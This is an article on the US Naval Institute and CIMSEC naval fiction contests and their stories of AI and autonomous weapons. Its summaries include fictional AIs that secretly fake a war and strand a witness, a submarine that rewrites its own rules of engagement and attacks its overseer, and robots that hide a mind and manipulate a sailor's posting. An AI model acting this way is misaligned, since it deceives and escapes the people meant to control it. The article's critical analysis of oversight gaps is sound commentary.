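# The US Naval Institute's fiction contests and their stories of AI and autonomous weapons at sea

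## How the contest began and how it was judged

The United States Naval Institute is a private, non-profit association in Annapolis, Maryland. Most of its members are serving or retired personnel of the Navy, Marine Corps and Coast Guard. In 2020, 2021 and 2022 it ran a short-story contest with the Center for International Maritime Security (CIMSEC), a non-profit that publishes writing on naval affairs online. Entrants could write about any kind of conflict at sea, and many of them imagined wars fought with artificial intelligence, autonomous weapons and uncrewed vessels.

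Fifteen naval officers founded the Institute in 1873. It has no official or funding ties to the Navy. Since 1874 it has published *Proceedings*, now a monthly magazine in which military professionals and civilians debate sea power. Its contests date from 1879, according to *U.S. Naval Institute Essay Contest Winners*, a page from the defence-electronics association AFCEA. The Institute was sponsoring fourteen contests, on subjects from cyber operations to naval history, by September 2024, when the U.S. Coast Guard's *ALCOAST 378/24* (2024) advertised one of them to its personnel. The Institute's book press had published Tom Clancy's first novel, *The Hunt for Red October*, but the short-story contest grew out of work that other organisations had begun.

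Stories about the next naval war go back much further than the contest. Hector Bywater's novel *The Great Pacific War* (1925) begins with a Japanese attack on the US Pacific Fleet, sixteen years before Pearl Harbor. *Army Press launches future warfare writing program*, from the U.S. Army, cites the book as a precedent and calls such fiction "a cousin to war-gaming", since both let people play out a scenario and prepare for it. In 2014 the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, set up a project on the art of future war under the writers August Cole and Max Brooks. CIMSEC held its first week of military fiction the same year, according to a PrivacyTools wiki article on the genre.

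Cole and the strategist Peter W. Singer call this kind of work useful fiction, meaning stories built on real research and technology to help readers think about future conflict. It is also called FICINT, short for "fictional intelligence", and the two men wrote a series for Defense One called *Fictional Intelligence*. They published *Ghost Fleet*, a thriller about a third world war, in 2015 and started a company, Useful Fiction, in 2021. In *Telling Tales*, an article about the firm, Cole explained that people in the Defense Department knew their conventional ways of thinking about the future "aren't sufficient". The company says that a narrative must convey "both facts and the human dimension" and that its goal is to "drive change". Stories written to change minds are advocacy as well as forecasts, and the firm shapes its stories to its customers' goals. Contest entrants weren't writing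 for a customer, but Cole and Singer were among their judges.

### The 2016 contest on autonomy

In 2016 CIMSEC and the Atlantic Council, not the Naval Institute, ran the forerunner of the joint contest, asking for stories about autonomy and future war. According to Cole's *CIMSEC & Atlantic Council Fiction Contest Winners*, the organisers supplied written cues, including an excerpt from *The Ionian Mission*, Patrick O'Brian's novel of the Royal Navy in the Napoleonic wars, and a report on autonomy by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon. Together, the cues prompted writers to consider what commanding a ship means once the ship has an AI.

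"Drone" can mean either a remotely piloted craft or an autonomous one. A remotely piloted craft has no pilot aboard, and a person controls it through a radio or satellite link. An autonomous craft can choose and carry out actions without a person directing each one. In Austin Reid's "Container of Lies", one of the 2016 entries, a merchant officer at a desk in Houston guides a container ship by satellite towards Norfolk, Virginia, with only four maintenance hands aboard. He knows only what the link shows him, so when his picture freezes, he has no idea that launchers hidden among the containers are firing cruise missiles. He hears of the attack on his car radio. The Shayu in Hal Wilson's "The Cod Squad", from the same contest, is an autonomous weapon, a cheap torpedo carrier that patrols the South Atlantic with no one steering it.

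The line is less clear in practice. Reid's ship will correct its own course if the officer does nothing. In Mike Barretta's "Looking Glass," a Marine Corps robot gains autonomy with each rank. It starts as a rifleman under an operator's control, becomes a semi-autonomous sergeant, and ends as a captain that is allowed to act alone. As a captain, it is sent to retake a hijacked relief ship but lets the hijackers keep the ship.

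Dmitry Filipoff, CIMSEC's director of online content, explained in *CIMSEC & Atlantic Council Fiction Contest on Autonomy and Future War* that the organisers received fifteen stories, more than they had expected, so they split the judging into two rounds. CIMSEC's editors removed the writers' names from the stories. Sally DeBoer, then CIMSEC's president, James Hasik of the Atlantic Council and the novelist Claude Berube divided the entries among themselves and sent their favourites to the second round. Larry Bond, who wrote *Red Storm Rising* with Clancy, joined Cole and Singer to choose the winner from five finalists. CIMSEC then published all fifteen stories, including two that were ineligible because their writers had ties to CIMSEC.

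The final judges unanimously chose Tim McGeehan's "The JAGMAN Cometh" for the $500 prize. McGeehan, a serving Navy officer, wrote it as an official investigation report; JAGMAN is the Navy's name for the legal manual that governs such inquiries. In the story, a Navy captain writing in May 2025 explains how Snakehead 573, an autonomous aircraft flying from an aircraft carrier, struck a clinic and killed twenty-six aid workers along with the man it was targeting.

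No single step toward that outcome looks reckless. Snakehead draws on a network of ground vehicles, small drones and fixed sensors. The network scores rival hypotheses about what its sensors detect, and the highest-scoring one becomes grounds for action if it meets set criteria. The network has classified a former warehouse as a command post because of its antennas, the radio traffic, the vehicles outside and the constant coming and going, but the building has housed a clinic for the past few weeks. A wanted man was wounded in an air strike that morning, and his comrades are driving him there for treatment.

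The mission commander has set the aircraft to fire without further permission only if the visual match is at least 95 per cent. The match is 90 per cent, so the aircraft requests permission. The commander never replies, because superiors are pressing for live video of a suicide bombing elsewhere in the city. The aircraft holds its fire and requests a better image from the network. A small drone scans the man's face as his companions carry him into the clinic. The match rises to 99.2 per cent, and the aircraft launches two weapons.

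The clinic was flying a Red Crescent flag. Eight days earlier, the contractor had restarted the network remotely and accidentally restored an old version of its software. That version came from the US Southern Command, which covers Latin America, where armed groups had hidden weapons and drug labs under the Red Cross emblem. The software might have learned to treat any red and white flag as a trick, but nobody can confirm this because that part of its learning can't be audited.

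McGeehan's investigator finds it paradoxical that a lower threshold would have saved the aid workers, by letting the aircraft hit the car on the road into the city. As a standing rule, a lower threshold looks worse, since a well-calibrated 90 per cent match picks the wrong man one time in ten. The commander's safeguard also tested only who the man was and left the network to determine what building he was in, a gap that no threshold could close. The captain recommends suspending automated engagements, building tools to audit the algorithms in real time, clearing the commander of negligence, and classifying the whole affair as a system malfunction.

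Singer admired the risk McGeehan took in telling a story in such a dull format. He said it captured "looming dilemmas in the use of autonomous robotics and sensors" and could imagine instructors teaching from it. Bond, who had read Navy investigations himself, saw the difficulty of commanding such complex systems as part of the story. Cole connected it to the debate over whether a human should be "in the loop", approving each attack, or "on the loop", supervising a machine that acts unless someone stops it. McGeehan's commander nominally has both roles, depending on the percentage, but is looking at another screen at the critical moment.

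Wilson's "The Cod Squad", which won the $250 second prize, is about an AI that runs a ship's systems. HMS *Kennet*, an ageing British fishery patrol vessel, is on its way to a second Falklands war. It was built for a crew of forty but carries fifteen, and software is meant to do the rest of the work. The software is unreliable. It needs three hard reboots before the ship reaches Ascension Island, serves coffee when the captain wants tea, and scolds a sailor every night about asthma he has never had. More seriously, it reports no fault in the anti-aircraft missiles while salt water is corroding their cables.

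Then a Shayu fires a torpedo, and the ship turns so hard that an officer's arm breaks. The torpedo misses. When two enemy corvettes appear, the captain orders a retreat, but the AI proposes continuing with the radar off, then switching it on briefly as a lure. He agrees. An F-35 overhead guides two missiles from a British frigate, sinking one corvette and crippling the other. By the last line, a young officer who had wanted to destroy the AI trusts it to protect them all.

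Cole found the swings between confidence and doubt believable. Bond praised Wilson for making the AI "a powerful interface" that links the officers to the ship's sensors and weapons. But the AI is more than an interface, because it talks the captain out of his own order. The crew's change of heart is understandable but harder to justify, since it comes after one successful plan and nobody aboard has found out why the same software missed the fault in the missiles.

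Other entrants gave the machines more freedom to go wrong. In Sydney Freedberg's "Cake by the Ocean", a finalist, the American and Chinese AIs secretly fake an undersea war so that no more people die in the real one, and maroon the young specialist who finds out. In Scott Cheney-Peters's "Stroll in the Park", a British commander hands a losing air battle to the software. The software sends two crewed jets ahead of the fleet and shoots them down so that the fireballs draw off a swarm of heat-seeking drones. The tactic works, and the widower of one of the pilots tells the story. Cheney-Peters, who founded CIMSEC, was not eligible for a prize.

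### The joint contest, 2020 to 2022

By then the Institute's own contributors were arguing for such machines. *Don't Be Afraid of the Robots* (2019), an Institute blog post, urged the Navy and Marine Corps to "push further and faster" on autonomy, a term it used for both machines acting independently and teams of humans and machines. A year later the Institute joined CIMSEC in asking for fiction.

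CIMSEC and *Proceedings* launched the contest as part of Project Trident, a CIMSEC programme on maritime security. CIMSEC's 2020 call was open to anyone, military or civilian, and asked for stories of 1,000 to 5,000 words. Filipoff reported in *Fiction Contest Week Concludes on CIMSEC* that it drew 122 stories, about eight times as many as in 2016. The 2020 subject was much broader, so the increase does not measure interest in AI. For the second year, CIMSEC (2021) kept the same prizes and judges but cut the limit to 3,000 words. For the third, Filipoff announced ten top stories but not the total number of entries.

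The U.S. Naval Institute's 2022 rules kept the 3,000-word limit, allowed one story per person, and again let anyone enter. The Institute invited historical fiction and alternate history as well as stories about the future, provided they shed light on the present. Jim Dietz had already written alternate history in 2020 with "Kill or Be Killed", in which American carriers escape Pearl Harbor and strike back at once. Entries closed on 15 September 2022, about eleven weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so entrants who wrote about a talking ship or an AI co-pilot did so before chatbots of that kind were in general use.

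First prize was $500, second $300 and third $200, each with a year's membership of both organisations. These prizes were small by the Institute's standards. Its 2024 General Prize Essay Contest, also limited to 3,000 words, paid the winner $6,000, according to the U.S. Coast Guard. The difference in years does not explain the gap, since a 2020 essay on mine warfare could earn $1,500 from the Institute and a 2021 essay on naval intelligence $5,000.

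Professionals entered the contest despite the pay. Lieutenant Commander Jon Paris, damage control assistant aboard the carrier *Nimitz*, submitted three stories. He told DVIDS, the US military's media service, that every author fears the blank page. Some of the 2016 writers also entered again. In 2020, Barretta took second prize and Wilson third, behind "Crowdfunded" by Mike Burke and Nicholas Nethery.

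Staff at the two organisations read every entry and passed the best stories to the judges. The judges in 2020 and 2021 were Cole, Singer, Bond, David Weber, Kathleen McGinnis and Ward Carroll, half of whom had also picked the 2016 winner. In the earlier calls for entries, the organisers promised that the judges would not know the writers' names, and in the 2022 rules they extended this promise to the staff who screened the entries.

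Under the 2020 announcement on the CIMSEC page, a reader named Henry asked whether the judges preferred speculation about weapons or stories about characters. Jimmy Drennan, then CIMSEC's president, replied that there was no preference for technology and that the panel would choose on "the quality of writing". Nobody committed to checking whether a weapon could work or a scenario was likely. Winning a prize therefore means that several novelists admired the story, but it is poor evidence that they found its forecast convincing.

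The winners are a small part of the contest fiction that survives, which matters to anyone reading it for its AI. Each year produced three prize stories, which ran in *Proceedings* or on the two organisations' websites. CIMSEC also published finalists, which were shortlisted but won nothing, in a yearly fiction week. It has continued the fiction week since the contest, most recently with *Fiction Week 2025* (Filipoff, 2025). By Filipoff's list, it ran twenty stories in 2020, seventeen of them finalists. Summing up that year's entries, Filipoff wrote that AI had shown "immense capability as an asset, but also extreme liability as an experiment". The seventeen finalists included the stories about the autonomous submarine and the sub-hunting AI co-pilot.

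## The 2020 stories: a hired drone, an autonomous submarine and an AI co-pilot

In all three prize stories of 2020, people make the important decisions, and machines fly, calculate or steer for them. Four of the finalists centre on an AI with some authority.

### The prize stories

"Crowdfunded", by Burke and Nethery, is set during a battle in the Algerian city of Oran in 2038. Lieutenant Holly Forrestal leads a platoon of Marines in powered armour against the army of a caliphate. Civilians watch wars live on the internet. Forrestal's radio operator, Lance Corporal Javon Hadley, joined her platoon after he was caught selling pirated combat footage to other Marines.

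Forrestal bends rules well before she hires anyone. Her Marines fill an enemy tunnel with riot foam, which suffocates the men inside, and she leaves the foam out of her report. They pack explosive into small printed quadcopters, although only Air Force drones are supposed to carry weapons. Battalion headquarters doubts her when she sends video of genetically enhanced enemy soldiers. Then a four-barrelled anti-aircraft gun in a parking structure fires on a squad in the open, and more enhanced soldiers come up through tunnels behind her. She asks for an air strike on the building, but battalion refuses because the area is a cultural site, perhaps a Roman fort, with a museum and a gift shop.

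Hadley asks, "Why don't we hire it done?" He has found Black Sea Solutions, a company in Belarus that protects merchant shipping with drones and has one free for the next thirty minutes. The company asks for coordinates, a satellite image and $93,000. Hadley has already set up a crowdfunding appeal and advertised it to veterans, and he suggests rewarding bigger donations with extra seconds of combat footage. The platoon sergeant warns that they will all go to prison. Forrestal replies that dead Marines are worse and tells Hadley to go ahead.

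The sergeant is in the basement, where his Marines have been fighting hand to hand, when two Hellfire missiles explode across the street. The platoon bought them instead of a guided bomb. The company cut its price because it hopes to expand into North Africa and thinks the strike will be good for its brand. Forrestal met the funding target by promising the backers a date to the year's ball. In the last line, the sergeant asks which of them will be taking the donors.

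Burke and Nethery never explain how much of the flying the drone does for itself, and it hardly matters to the plot, because the platoon hires it to get round the officer who can say no. Nobody at the company asks about the museum, or whether anyone besides the gunners is in the parking structure. Burke and Nethery side with the platoon. Battalion is wrong about the enhanced soldiers, the missiles arrive in time, and the story ends before any investigator can count the damage. It is a weak argument for hired strikes, because the same website would have served an officer with worse judgement, or the enemy.

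Walker Mills interviewed the two men about their assumptions in *Sea Control 216*, an episode of CIMSEC's podcast. The episode's reading list includes Nethery's article "Prepare to Fight in Megacities", Mills's own on fighting underground, and *Starship Troopers* and *Old Man's War*, novels about armoured or enhanced infantry. The city, the tunnels and the armour have clear precedents in these works, but nothing on the list is obviously about mercenaries or crowdfunding. The exploding quadcopters are close to Nethery's work as an Army bomb-disposal technician countering improvised explosives for NATO.

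Private companies also do the fighting in "Letter of Marque", which won Wilson third prize. A letter of marque is a government's licence for a private crew to capture enemy ships. In the story, China and the United States are at war, and the British Crown has granted a letter to a company in Zürich. In Indonesia's Lombok Strait, the company's vessel, the *Rawalpindi*, ambushes the *Hainan Bonanza*, a Chinese tanker longer than the Empire State Building is tall.

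The *Rawalpindi*'s AI fills a whole cabin and keeps overheating in air scorched by forest fires. First Officer Larissa Barr wants to wait until the crew can cool it, because without it they can't simulate what lies ahead. The captain refuses and sends her with the boarding party so that a senior officer can keep watch in the AI's place. The boarders expect an unarmed crew but meet armed guards. On the bridge, Barr plugs in a USB stick. Its software locks every control panel on the tanker and opens a forgotten remote-access program on an old Windows machine, which the *Rawalpindi*'s AI uses to steer the tanker away. As in Wilson's 2016 story, the AI is unreliable and people make up for its failures. The tanker suffers most from its computers, though, because its control network lets the thieves take over the whole ship at once.

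In Barretta's "Black September", the second-prize story, Grace trains as an accountant, but by the time she graduates, software does the work. At a recruiting office, a testing machine chats with her about her family and her ethics, then keeps asking "Do you care?" until she answers. She becomes the remote partner of a commando she knows only by his call sign. Quantum computers put her intelligence reports straight into his mind, and an AI combines satellite data with readings from microscopic sensors to show him the battlefield.

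The commando is chasing a loose nuclear weapon in Pakistan. A watch officer speaks the code word that ranks the mission above the commando's life. Grace can't avoid passing it on, because once she hears it, it is in his head too. The commando destroys the weapon and barely survives. Grace's next assignment is to win his love and perhaps marry him, because the government thinks he is too dangerous to live alone as a civilian. Machines have rated the pair 61 per cent compatible, and drugs help make up the difference. The recruiter presents the scheme as voluntary, but Grace concludes that this is "not exactly true". People give the orders throughout, but she and the commando have little say in them.

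### The finalists about AI

In "Petrel," by Dylan and Trevor Phillips-Levine, an AI of that name replaces the co-pilot of a Navy helicopter hunting submarines. It plans the search, reads the sensors and gives the two remaining crew members their orders. The pilot, Splash, can overrule it, and does so when he hovers to lower a sonar on a cable against its advice. He gets the contact he wanted, but only after Petrel tells the crew how deep to listen.

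Petrel then reports that the first engine is at 690°C and rising, and tells him to leave the hover. Splash stays because the second engine is hotter, at 700°C. But the second engine's temperature is steady, while the first's has climbed from 650°C since the hover began. The first engine fails. A voice recites the emergency steps, and Splash carries them out before he has time to read his instruments.

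After that he does as Petrel says. The AI compares the raw sonar data with records of known submarines and finds a target that the sensor operator can't see on his screen. It calls for the switch that arms the torpedo. Splash turns it on, noting that Petrel at least needs him to satisfy the "Human in the Loop" requirements. The reader learns that this is an exercise only when the torpedo hits a training drone.

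The two writers, both naval aviators, recommend the machine. In their future the Navy is short of pilots, and Petrel both fills a seat and makes the crew better at finding submarines. The crew "just had to trust it". But their plot also gives a reason to hesitate, because Splash has no separate means of checking the target, so his hand on the switch meets the rule without adding much judgement. Petrel is also never wrong in the story. One success against a training drone is little evidence of what it would do with a friendly submarine, or of how a crew that had learned to defer would notice a mistake.

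Plotkin's "Nautilus" follows USS *Nautilus*, the US Navy's first fully autonomous submarine, which has no crew. Its rules of engagement allow it to kill only if someone attacks it. It is lying in wait in the Philippine Sea when a Chinese container ship approaches, supposedly bound for Papua New Guinea but on an odd course that will bring it near Guam. Military trucks had delivered the ship's cargo at night to a closed section of the port. *Nautilus* infers that the containers hide 200 missiles meant for the American air base on Guam.

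When the ship suddenly turns, the submarine's estimate of hostile intent reaches 99.3 per cent. *Nautilus* raises its antenna, finds every channel dead and estimates a 96.9 per cent chance that an enemy caused the silence. Then it changes its own rules of engagement and fires six torpedoes.

A solar storm has disrupted communications across the Pacific. The Navy sends a second submarine, the *Abraham Lincoln*, to bring *Nautilus* home or, if necessary, sink it. The *Lincoln*'s probe drills into several hundred containers in the wreck and finds nothing military. When the two submarines meet, the *Lincoln*'s commander uses an underwater modem to tell *Nautilus* about the storm. *Nautilus* replies that it has accounted for the storm and still expects an attack. It also points out that many of the cargo containers remain unopened.

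That last reply is more reasonable than it sounds. Suppose the ship carried 10,000 containers and the probe drilled 300 at random. If 200 of them held one missile each, the probe would miss every missile in only about one search in 400. If the Chinese had packed the same missiles four to a container, it would miss them all in more than one search in five. The reasoning about the blackout is harder to defend, because *Nautilus* counted the silence as evidence of war and kept its conclusion after learning that it had a natural cause.

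A Chinese submarine then attacks, and *Nautilus* destroys it, saving the *Lincoln*. *Nautilus* proposes that the two of them attack a Chinese carrier group together, which would raise the chance of success from 23.8 to 46.3 per cent. The commander refuses because they have no such orders. *Nautilus* sends a last message, "I am sorry", and the *Lincoln* detects a torpedo. Six months later, an admiral at Pearl Harbor reads the final report. Both submarines are lost, a Chinese carrier has sunk, and the Navy has cancelled the programme. He says goodbye to the *Abraham Lincoln* as he would to a daughter, which reveals that the commander, who doubted sentient machines, was one herself.

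Fleet headquarters could normally overrule *Nautilus*, but in the storm the only check left is another armed machine. That second machine obeys its orders to the end, so Plotkin seems to be warning against letting a machine rewrite its own limits when it loses contact, rather than against all autonomous submarines. Limits that *Nautilus* couldn't change would have saved the container ship, but they would also have kept it idle if the missiles were real, and Plotkin never settles whether they were.

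The machine in Jacob Parakilas's "Prisoner of the Shallows" can't rewrite its limits, but they fail for a different reason. Hendricks is an autonomous US Navy vessel programmed to follow lawful orders and disregard illegal ones. He is helping the Nigerian navy patrol Lagos, which is now mostly under water, and for several pages readers could mistake him for a man at the helm.

A Nigerian gunboat fires on a diving platform and kills two people. Hendricks logs probable civilian deaths and a probable breach of the rules of engagement, and asks for a legal review. A surviving diver shouts in Hausa, a language the Navy hasn't installed. Headquarters tells Hendricks to rely for translation on his local partners, the men who did the shooting. Then two fishing boats drag a wire across the craft and disable it with an electric charge.

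In captivity, Hendricks tries to destroy himself as ordered, but the charges fail. An insurgent who calls herself Blessing questions him by text. She says the dead were a woman's sons and that the family was recovering its own property. Hendricks answers that he can't verify this. Blessing replies that the Navy gives him "just enough information to follow illegal orders" and to believe them legal. He accuses her of using the family as bait, and she doesn't deny it. She then asks whether he would miss being part of the world, and he has no answer. The insurgents strip out his weapons, his drone and his best sensors and let him go. His radio works, but he leaves it off and listens.

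Parakilas, a foreign-policy analyst, has found a real weakness in a common safeguard. Telling a machine to refuse illegal orders does little good if the people giving the orders also control the information it receives. At the end, Hendricks may have begun to think for himself, but his superiors would see a damaged warship that has stopped reporting after a day or more in enemy hands, and they would have good reason to fear that someone had tampered with it.

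Gaskey asks for more sympathy in "Awoken". Seaman Andrea Jones is sent to pack up century-old robots on a ship that the Navy is about to retire. The first military robots were truly intelligent, but manufacturers deliberately keep the current ones polite, obedient and dull. Among the old machines, Jones finds a combat robot that served with the Navy's special forces, a model supposedly wiped out in the Third World War. A cheerful little repair robot tries to steer her away from it, and she catches the repair robot lying.

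The ship's AI then takes over her tablet and explains that the repair robot carries the mind of the old combat machine, which became self-aware after years of fighting and can't stop reliving what it did. The AIs studied Jones's school records, psychological profile and past dealings with machines, and picked her because she scored higher than any trainee before her. They want her to persuade other people that AIs are more than equipment, but the story ends before she replies.

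These machines officially decide very little, but they have moved a mind between bodies, concealed it and arranged a sailor's posting, all without telling the humans in charge. Only the most junior person aboard is in a position to object. Gaskey, a firefighter and paramedic, plainly wants her to help, and it is easy to pity a veteran haunted by combat. But the proof that the robots are conscious comes from tests they ran on themselves, and they have presented it to the person they judged most likely to believe them.

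### Winnefeld and the undersea network

In other stories on Filipoff's list of finalists, AI is in the background or missing. Christopher Giraldi's "Wolfpack Four Six" has a patrol aircraft that works with semi-autonomous drones and carries nuclear torpedoes. In Ross Baxter's "The Price of Fish", the Royal Navy puts trackers in cod to police its waters without ships. Brian Kerg's "Don't Give Up the Ship" is about Marines with naval mines who are bored in the jungle while other units defend Taiwan.

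Retired Admiral James Winnefeld, once the second-highest-ranking officer in the US military, published "AI Surprise in the Black Ditch", a story about a Chinese undersea network off Taiwan, in *Proceedings* in January 2021. He was a finalist in that season's contest with a different story, "Reunion", which has no AI in it. "Reunion" is set in 1984 and follows an American pilot who ejects near Iran, drifts ashore and escapes in an Iranian F-14 with an Iranian officer who wants to defect.

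"Black Ditch" is connected to the competition only by its author and publisher. It is not among the twenty stories that Filipoff listed, so it was neither a prize story nor a finalist. *Winnefeld Writes 'AI Surprise in the Black Ditch'* (2021), a notice from Georgia Tech, where he taught, calls it short fiction for the Naval Institute and mentions no contest.

The notice quotes a passage about SpiderNet08, a field of devices in the Taiwan Strait. It was the first field China laid, but it is numbered eight because eight is the luckiest number. One device, #08-023, learns the position and status of the others and then reports at intervals on the sounds they all pick up. Winnefeld calls the device "she" and the others her sisters.

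Winnefeld had earlier written about mine warfare in *Proceedings* with Captain Nadeem Syed Ahmad. The U.S. Naval Institute's *New Tech Will Take Navy Beyond Mines* responded to that discussion and described new concepts for placing canisters underwater in advance, ready to release drones, missiles or torpedoes. These American concepts resembled the Chinese network in the story. Useful Fiction returned to the subject in March 2026 with a story for a NATO research centre about intelligent mines that adapt to countermeasures and strike targets at sea, on land and in the air.

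## The 2021 and 2022 stories: jammed links, drone swarms and AI commanders

First prize in 2021 went to James Schmitt, an Air Force captain who had logged more than 2,500 hours on combat and support missions with the MQ-9 Reaper, an armed drone that a pilot and a camera operator control by satellite. His story, *Security by Obsolescence*, opens with two people watching the East China Sea from what seems to be a cockpit. One is bored, and the other hopes that a wake in the water will lead to a submarine. Then the radar and camera screens freeze, and the reader learns that the two, Captain Hal Slotsma and Corporal Sam London, are sitting in a shipping container in Hawaii.

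That surprise and the rest of the plot depend on the aircraft being remotely piloted. The Chinese jam the Reaper's link, which leaves nobody in control of it, so they don't have to shoot it down. Slotsma rings a technician, who tells him that everyone has lost contact. The phone works only because it has switched to an old satellite constellation in the X band, a range of radio frequencies. Nobody uses those satellites now, and the technician guesses that the Chinese have scrapped the jammers for them. He calls this "security by obsolescence".

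Slotsma then remembers a dull detail from a briefing. A new emergency procedure told crews to switch off one of the aircraft's automatic checklists because the engineers had left it set to the same X-band backup, so the Reaper can still use the old satellites. Although he is supposed to coordinate with others first, the technician reads out the settings, and the picture comes back blurred.

It shows a China Coast Guard ship and several huge car carriers heading for the Senkakus, islands that Japan controls and China claims. The aircraft's sensors pick up a radio link from every ship to Fuzhou, where the Chinese army has a headquarters. Slotsma concludes that the carriers hold enough military equipment to occupy the islands before anyone can object. He can't reach his superiors, fighters would arrive too late, and he doesn't want to start a world war.

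He props his phone on a stand and streams the video on Twitch, a site best known for gaming. Marine liaison officers alert the Japan Coast Guard, which sends the stream to local fishing crews, and small boats begin to gather around the islands. Slotsma calls the Chinese on the distress frequency, one of the few they have left clear. A voice in perfect English warns him of live firing and possible "unintentional damage". He reads out the stream's address, and the number of viewers jumps. The Chinese announce citations for unauthorised fishing and a fine for flying the aircraft unsafely, and the carriers turn back.

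Slotsma breaks a rule at nearly every step. He uses satellites without clearance, broadcasts a military video feed and abandons a radio script so strict that pilots have supposedly lost their qualification over one wrong word. Software could have done the same only if it were free to break its instructions, like Plotkin's *Nautilus*, the submarine in the 2020 contest story that rewrote its own rules.

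Schmitt makes a good case for keeping an inventive person at the controls, but he gives his captain a lot of luck. The Chinese have to decide that violence on camera would do them more harm than the islands are worth. If they decide otherwise, they can't hurt anyone in Hawaii, and the fishermen suffer for Slotsma's mistake. The jamming is also conveniently uneven. The internet is too slow for military chat and the desk phone is dead, yet a mobile phone can carry live video and reach the Marine liaison officers, so Slotsma could also have called someone for orders.

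### The other 2021 prize stories

In "Bone Daddy", the second-prize story, which appeared in CIMSEC's *Fiction Contest Week*, Barretta uses a communications failure to leave a lieutenant with a decision an admiral would normally make. Lieutenant Andrew Cohen gets a Navy B-1B bomber off the runway on Guam with half its crew while Chinese ballistic missiles are destroying the air base. Satellite navigation and communications have failed, so nobody can authorise an attack. Cohen takes the sixteen anti-ship missiles in the bays as his orders to attack. Much later, a data link from a surveillance drone shows him two American and three Chinese carrier groups fighting each other.

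The bomber has a crew, but its missiles are partly autonomous. Together they work out how to defeat the destroyers guarding the Chinese carriers, then present the plan to Cohen "as if he could come up with something better". Cohen clears the missiles for release. One crashes when a wing fails to open, and the other fifteen form three groups and time their 200-mile flights to arrive within milliseconds of each other. Cohen chose to join the battle and his crewman designated the targets, but Chinese fighters are closing in and neither man has time to examine the plan. Barretta treats the approval as a formality. He is more interested in the injured airmen on Guam, who fill the craters with shovels and a front loader so that the bomber can land.

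Williscroft's *Reality Hack*, the third-prize story, centers on a virtual-reality trainer. A Navy diver is sent to sabotage a Chinese listening array off Hainan. The mission ends in agony, and he starts again with a slightly different team at a slightly different depth, until he begins to remember. An officer tells him that Chinese hackers broke into the system during his training and looped the mission. In the last lines, in another room, a Chinese technician hands him tea and suggests they see what he has discovered "this time".

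AI plays little part in this story, since people on both sides run the simulation and nobody fires a real weapon. Unlike Schmitt's link, this one stays open, but the enemy uses it to reach the diver, who can no longer tell which side he is reporting to.

### A drone swarm and an empty ship

CIMSEC also published seven finalists that year, and two of them are mainly about automation. In *The Baffin Bay Turkey Shoot*, Matson imagines a newly independent Greenland in 2077 that has lost most of its ice and has one of the last healthy fisheries in the world. China sends four factory ships, thirty-six trawlers and a naval escort to take the fish. Lieutenant Tame Larsen flies out to meet them in a powered suit, leading a platoon of commandos. Most of the commandos have twenty drones each, and the whole force has almost 300 machines.

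Matson spells out who may give which orders. A ground station in Denmark steers the swarm on autopilot as far as the coast. Larsen asks the operations centre at Thule for permission to attack, and an officer there grants it. Larsen then takes local command, rearranges the formation with one short burst of data, and orders the launch against ships that a reconnaissance drone has identified.

The story never tests this arrangement, because the Greenlanders' radios never fail. Danish operators, with American and Canadian help, falsify the Chinese fleet's satellite signals until it is 200 kilometres from where its instruments place it. Cloud hides the stars, so the navigators can't use them to check their position. Thirteen small uncrewed craft carry beacons that show up on charts as a field of icebergs, and the fleet steers around it, closer to Thule.

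The false positions also bring the fleet over a new minefield. The mines work together, identify ships by the noise of their propellers and machinery, and strike without anyone in the story approving a target. Larsen has told his commandos not to sink the factory ships, because Greenland needs the catch, so the plan relies on the mines to recognize those ships by sound and spare them, which they do without error. A rescue ship brings back several dozen prisoners and more than a hundred bodies. Larsen, a former fisherman, pities the men in the water. The trawlers carried automatic cannon, which makes the attack easier to justify, but the mines cannot detect guns on deck from the sound of a propeller.

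In Karl Flynn's "Any Clime and Place", another finalist, a person has more direct control over firing. Marines on an islet near Taiwan have an armoured vehicle whose software looks for threats and can turn the turret towards any it finds, but a lieutenant gives the order to fire.

Nordquist's *Fishbowl in a Barrel* begins with almost the same scene as Schmitt's story. From a control station on land, Verity Patel and William McFadden lose contact with the *Samjogo*, an uncrewed container ship carrying a brigade's equipment to Seoul because South Korea expects the North to collapse. The pair improvise as well as Slotsma does. McFadden finds the ship through the satellites that follow it, then takes over a small harbour-survey drone on its stern and flies it up to the communications relay, which has blown up and melted. Thousands of tiny drones are diving at the ship's control equipment, and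 the last image the pair receive is an explosion.

Slotsma's enemies only jammed a link, so switching to another frequency restored it. The *Samjogo*'s attackers destroy the link equipment on the ship itself, and with nobody aboard to steer, the people ashore cannot regain control. Investigators question the two operators for seven hours and conclude that the ship has disappeared. Nobody notices that its satellites are still moving west. The ship then rams a sea wall at the Disneyland resort in Hong Kong, the flooding kills hundreds, and a Chinese news channel reports an American invasion.

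No one admits to authorising any of this. The US government says that China hijacked the ship, and Nordquist never reveals who sent the small drones or whether anyone steered for the wall. One clue points to the ship's own software. McFadden mentions early on that restarting the system has probably triggered a recovery program, a safety feature for docking at an unfamiliar port without help from shore, and jokes, "Any port in a storm." If the damaged ship was still running that program, the program caused hundreds of deaths.

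### Missile boats and borrowed missiles

Francisco, the 2022 winner, had served on Navy patrol boats. In *Bulldogs Away*, four small missile boats leave Guam at night to attack a Chinese invasion fleet. The war has degraded satellite navigation and communications, and everyone has planned for it. Lieutenant Benjamin Bannon gets his orders in person the day before. At sea the boats keep radio silence and signal with infrared lamps, and their commanders have drilled the attack so often that each can fight almost alone.

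Bannon finds the arithmetic depressing. His radar is 15 feet above the water and his main target's flight deck is at 90, so he expects to detect the ship at no more than 15 nautical miles. His estimate is about right, since the usual formula for radar range over the horizon, 1.23 times the sum of the square roots of the two heights in feet, gives 16. His old Harpoon missiles need nearly two minutes to cover the distance, long enough for a well-drilled crew to shoot them down.

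Each boat first launches six small drones that imitate a Harpoon's radar. Aboard the target, a Chinese officer demands to know how Harpoons can be flying at 61 knots. His crew shoot down four drones and stop two of the four real missiles, but the other two set the ship on fire. The drones are remotely piloted, at least at the end, when Bannon's chief steers two of them into the ship's superstructure. They also help Bannon decide whether to fire, since he gives the order only once he is satisfied that he has identified the target, which the chief is watching through a drone's camera. Otherwise the drones play a small part in the story. The sailors win with lamps, practice and, when a frigate blocks the way home, an anti-tank missile fired from the roof of a boat.

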